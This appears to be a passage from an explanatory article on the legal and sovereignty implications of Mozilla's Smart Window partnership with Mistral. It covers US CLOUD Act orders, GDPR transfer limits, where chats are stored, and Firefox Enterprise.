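American courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Europe. The US Congress made this explicit in the 2018 CLOUD Act, after Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The act requires communications and cloud providers within US jurisdiction to produce data covered by a valid order if it is in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant to get the content of messages. The act concerns criminal investigations, and other laws govern foreign intelligence.

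Under Article 48 of the EU's GDPR, a foreign court order isn't enough by itself to justify sending personal data abroad. The order must normally rest on an international agreement, unless the company has another ground for the transfer that the GDPR accepts. An American provider can therefore face an order that American law requires it to obey but European law forbids it to obey. When French senators asked a Microsoft France executive in June 2025 whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, he said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened.

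If American investigators wanted the Smart Window chats of a user in Lyon, they could serve an order on Mozilla in the United States. If Mozilla keeps its promises, it would have no transcript to hand over, because the chats are stored on the user's computer. It may have the account's email address, some connection records and any conversation the user chose to share as feedback. If Google or Amazon hosted the model, investigators could also approach that company, but it would have little to hand over if it had deleted the prompts.

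Deletion therefore protects this user more than the model's country of origin does. OMG! Ubuntu's reviewer wrote in March that the choice of host could affect which governments or agencies had access to people's questions. This concern is justified, but it applies to Mozilla as well as the host.

Choosing Mistral doesn't rule out US legal orders for data either, because a foreign company that does enough business in the United States can fall within US jurisdiction, and Mistral has customers there. French authorities can also demand data from Mistral under French law, so a sovereign service that protects people from foreign governments doesn't necessarily protect them from their own.

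Mozilla's proxy hides the user's IP address from Mistral, but it does so by putting an American company between a French user and a French supplier.

Better hardware could reduce the need to trust any of these companies. *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox* describes "confidential computing", in which a chip isolates the data during inference so that even the server's operator can't read it. This often slows inference by less than 5%. But the usual interface for calling hosted models doesn't guarantee this protection, and neither Mozilla nor Mistral has said that Smart Window uses it. The engineer writes that AI on servers "remains a compromise" until such protection is standard.

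### European demand and Firefox Enterprise

European governments and companies have become more anxious about depending on American technology, and Mistral's sales have benefited. Public money now supports the company directly, through the Scaleup Europe Fund and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, which joined the September round.

European buyers have also started to treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. In October 2025, the European Commission published a framework for scoring cloud suppliers on eight aspects of sovereignty, including ownership, exposure to foreign law and supply chains, so a supplier can do well on one and badly on another. Under a similar approach, Mistral's nationality would earn Smart Window some credit, but the other aspects would count too.

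Mozilla also appealed to these buyers on 12 October 2026, less than a month after the Mistral deal, when it presented Firefox Enterprise, a version of Firefox with a management console that an organisation can run on its own servers. IT staff can use the console to set browser policies, control how data moves through the browser and restrict the use of AI. Mozilla says the product works with an organisation's existing identity and security systems.

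Mozilla can't offer European ownership, so it defines the problem as dependence. It writes in the post that ideas of sovereignty vary across Europe but lead to the same practical question of how much technological dependence to accept. Mozilla's main selling point is Gecko, the software that turns code into web pages in Firefox, which it calls the only major browser engine developed outside Google and Apple. Chrome, Edge and Brave all rely on Google's engine.

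This argument is reasonable, and it is strong for the browser itself. A ministry that moved from Chrome to Firefox Enterprise would still use American software, but it would no longer depend on Google's engine and could keep the management data on its own machines.

Anthony Enzor-DeMeo says in the same post that choice is an illusion when every option rests on the same technology. Smart Window may not pass that test. If Google Cloud hosts all the models in the menu, users can choose among three developers, but one company supplies the computing for all of them. Mozilla could address this doubt by saying which companies host the models.

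### Is a European supplier enough?

Supporters can fairly call the deal a first step toward sovereignty, because Europe can't have an independent AI industry without companies that build models, and those companies need users as well as investors. Mozilla argues that joining an independent browser with a European developer gives "people and institutions greater access to useful, responsible AI". French users also got an assistant with official support for their language before most of Europe did. Belfiore's headline credits Mistral for that, although Mozilla had opened Smart Window to France two weeks before it announced the deal.

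There is also a case for offering a variety of models, whatever the supplier's nationality. With American, Chinese and French developers to choose from, Firefox is less exposed to one government's export rules or one company's change of plan.

Sceptics can reply that almost everything around the model is still American. Mozilla makes the browser, receives the prompts and depends on Google for most of its income, and Google's model may still create the Memories. On this view, Mistral supplies a replaceable part and Mozilla gets to advertise a European product. The money also supports the sceptics, since a few million dollars a year would hardly strengthen a company that has just raised €3 billion.

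The sceptics are right about control, but a wider choice of developers has some value, as supporters say. Sovereignty, as Mistral uses the term, requires an organisation to run the model itself, so Mistral could more easily defend the deal as a gain in choice.

Smart Window does allow something close to that. A university or a ministry could run Mistral Small 4 on its own servers and have its staff enter the server's address in Firefox as a custom model. It would have to buy and maintain at least two data-centre chips, and web searches would still go to outside servers. But the staff's prompts would bypass Mozilla's server and go to a European model on their employer's own European servers. Organisations could do this without the partnership, because Mistral had published the model's weights in March and Firefox already accepted custom models.
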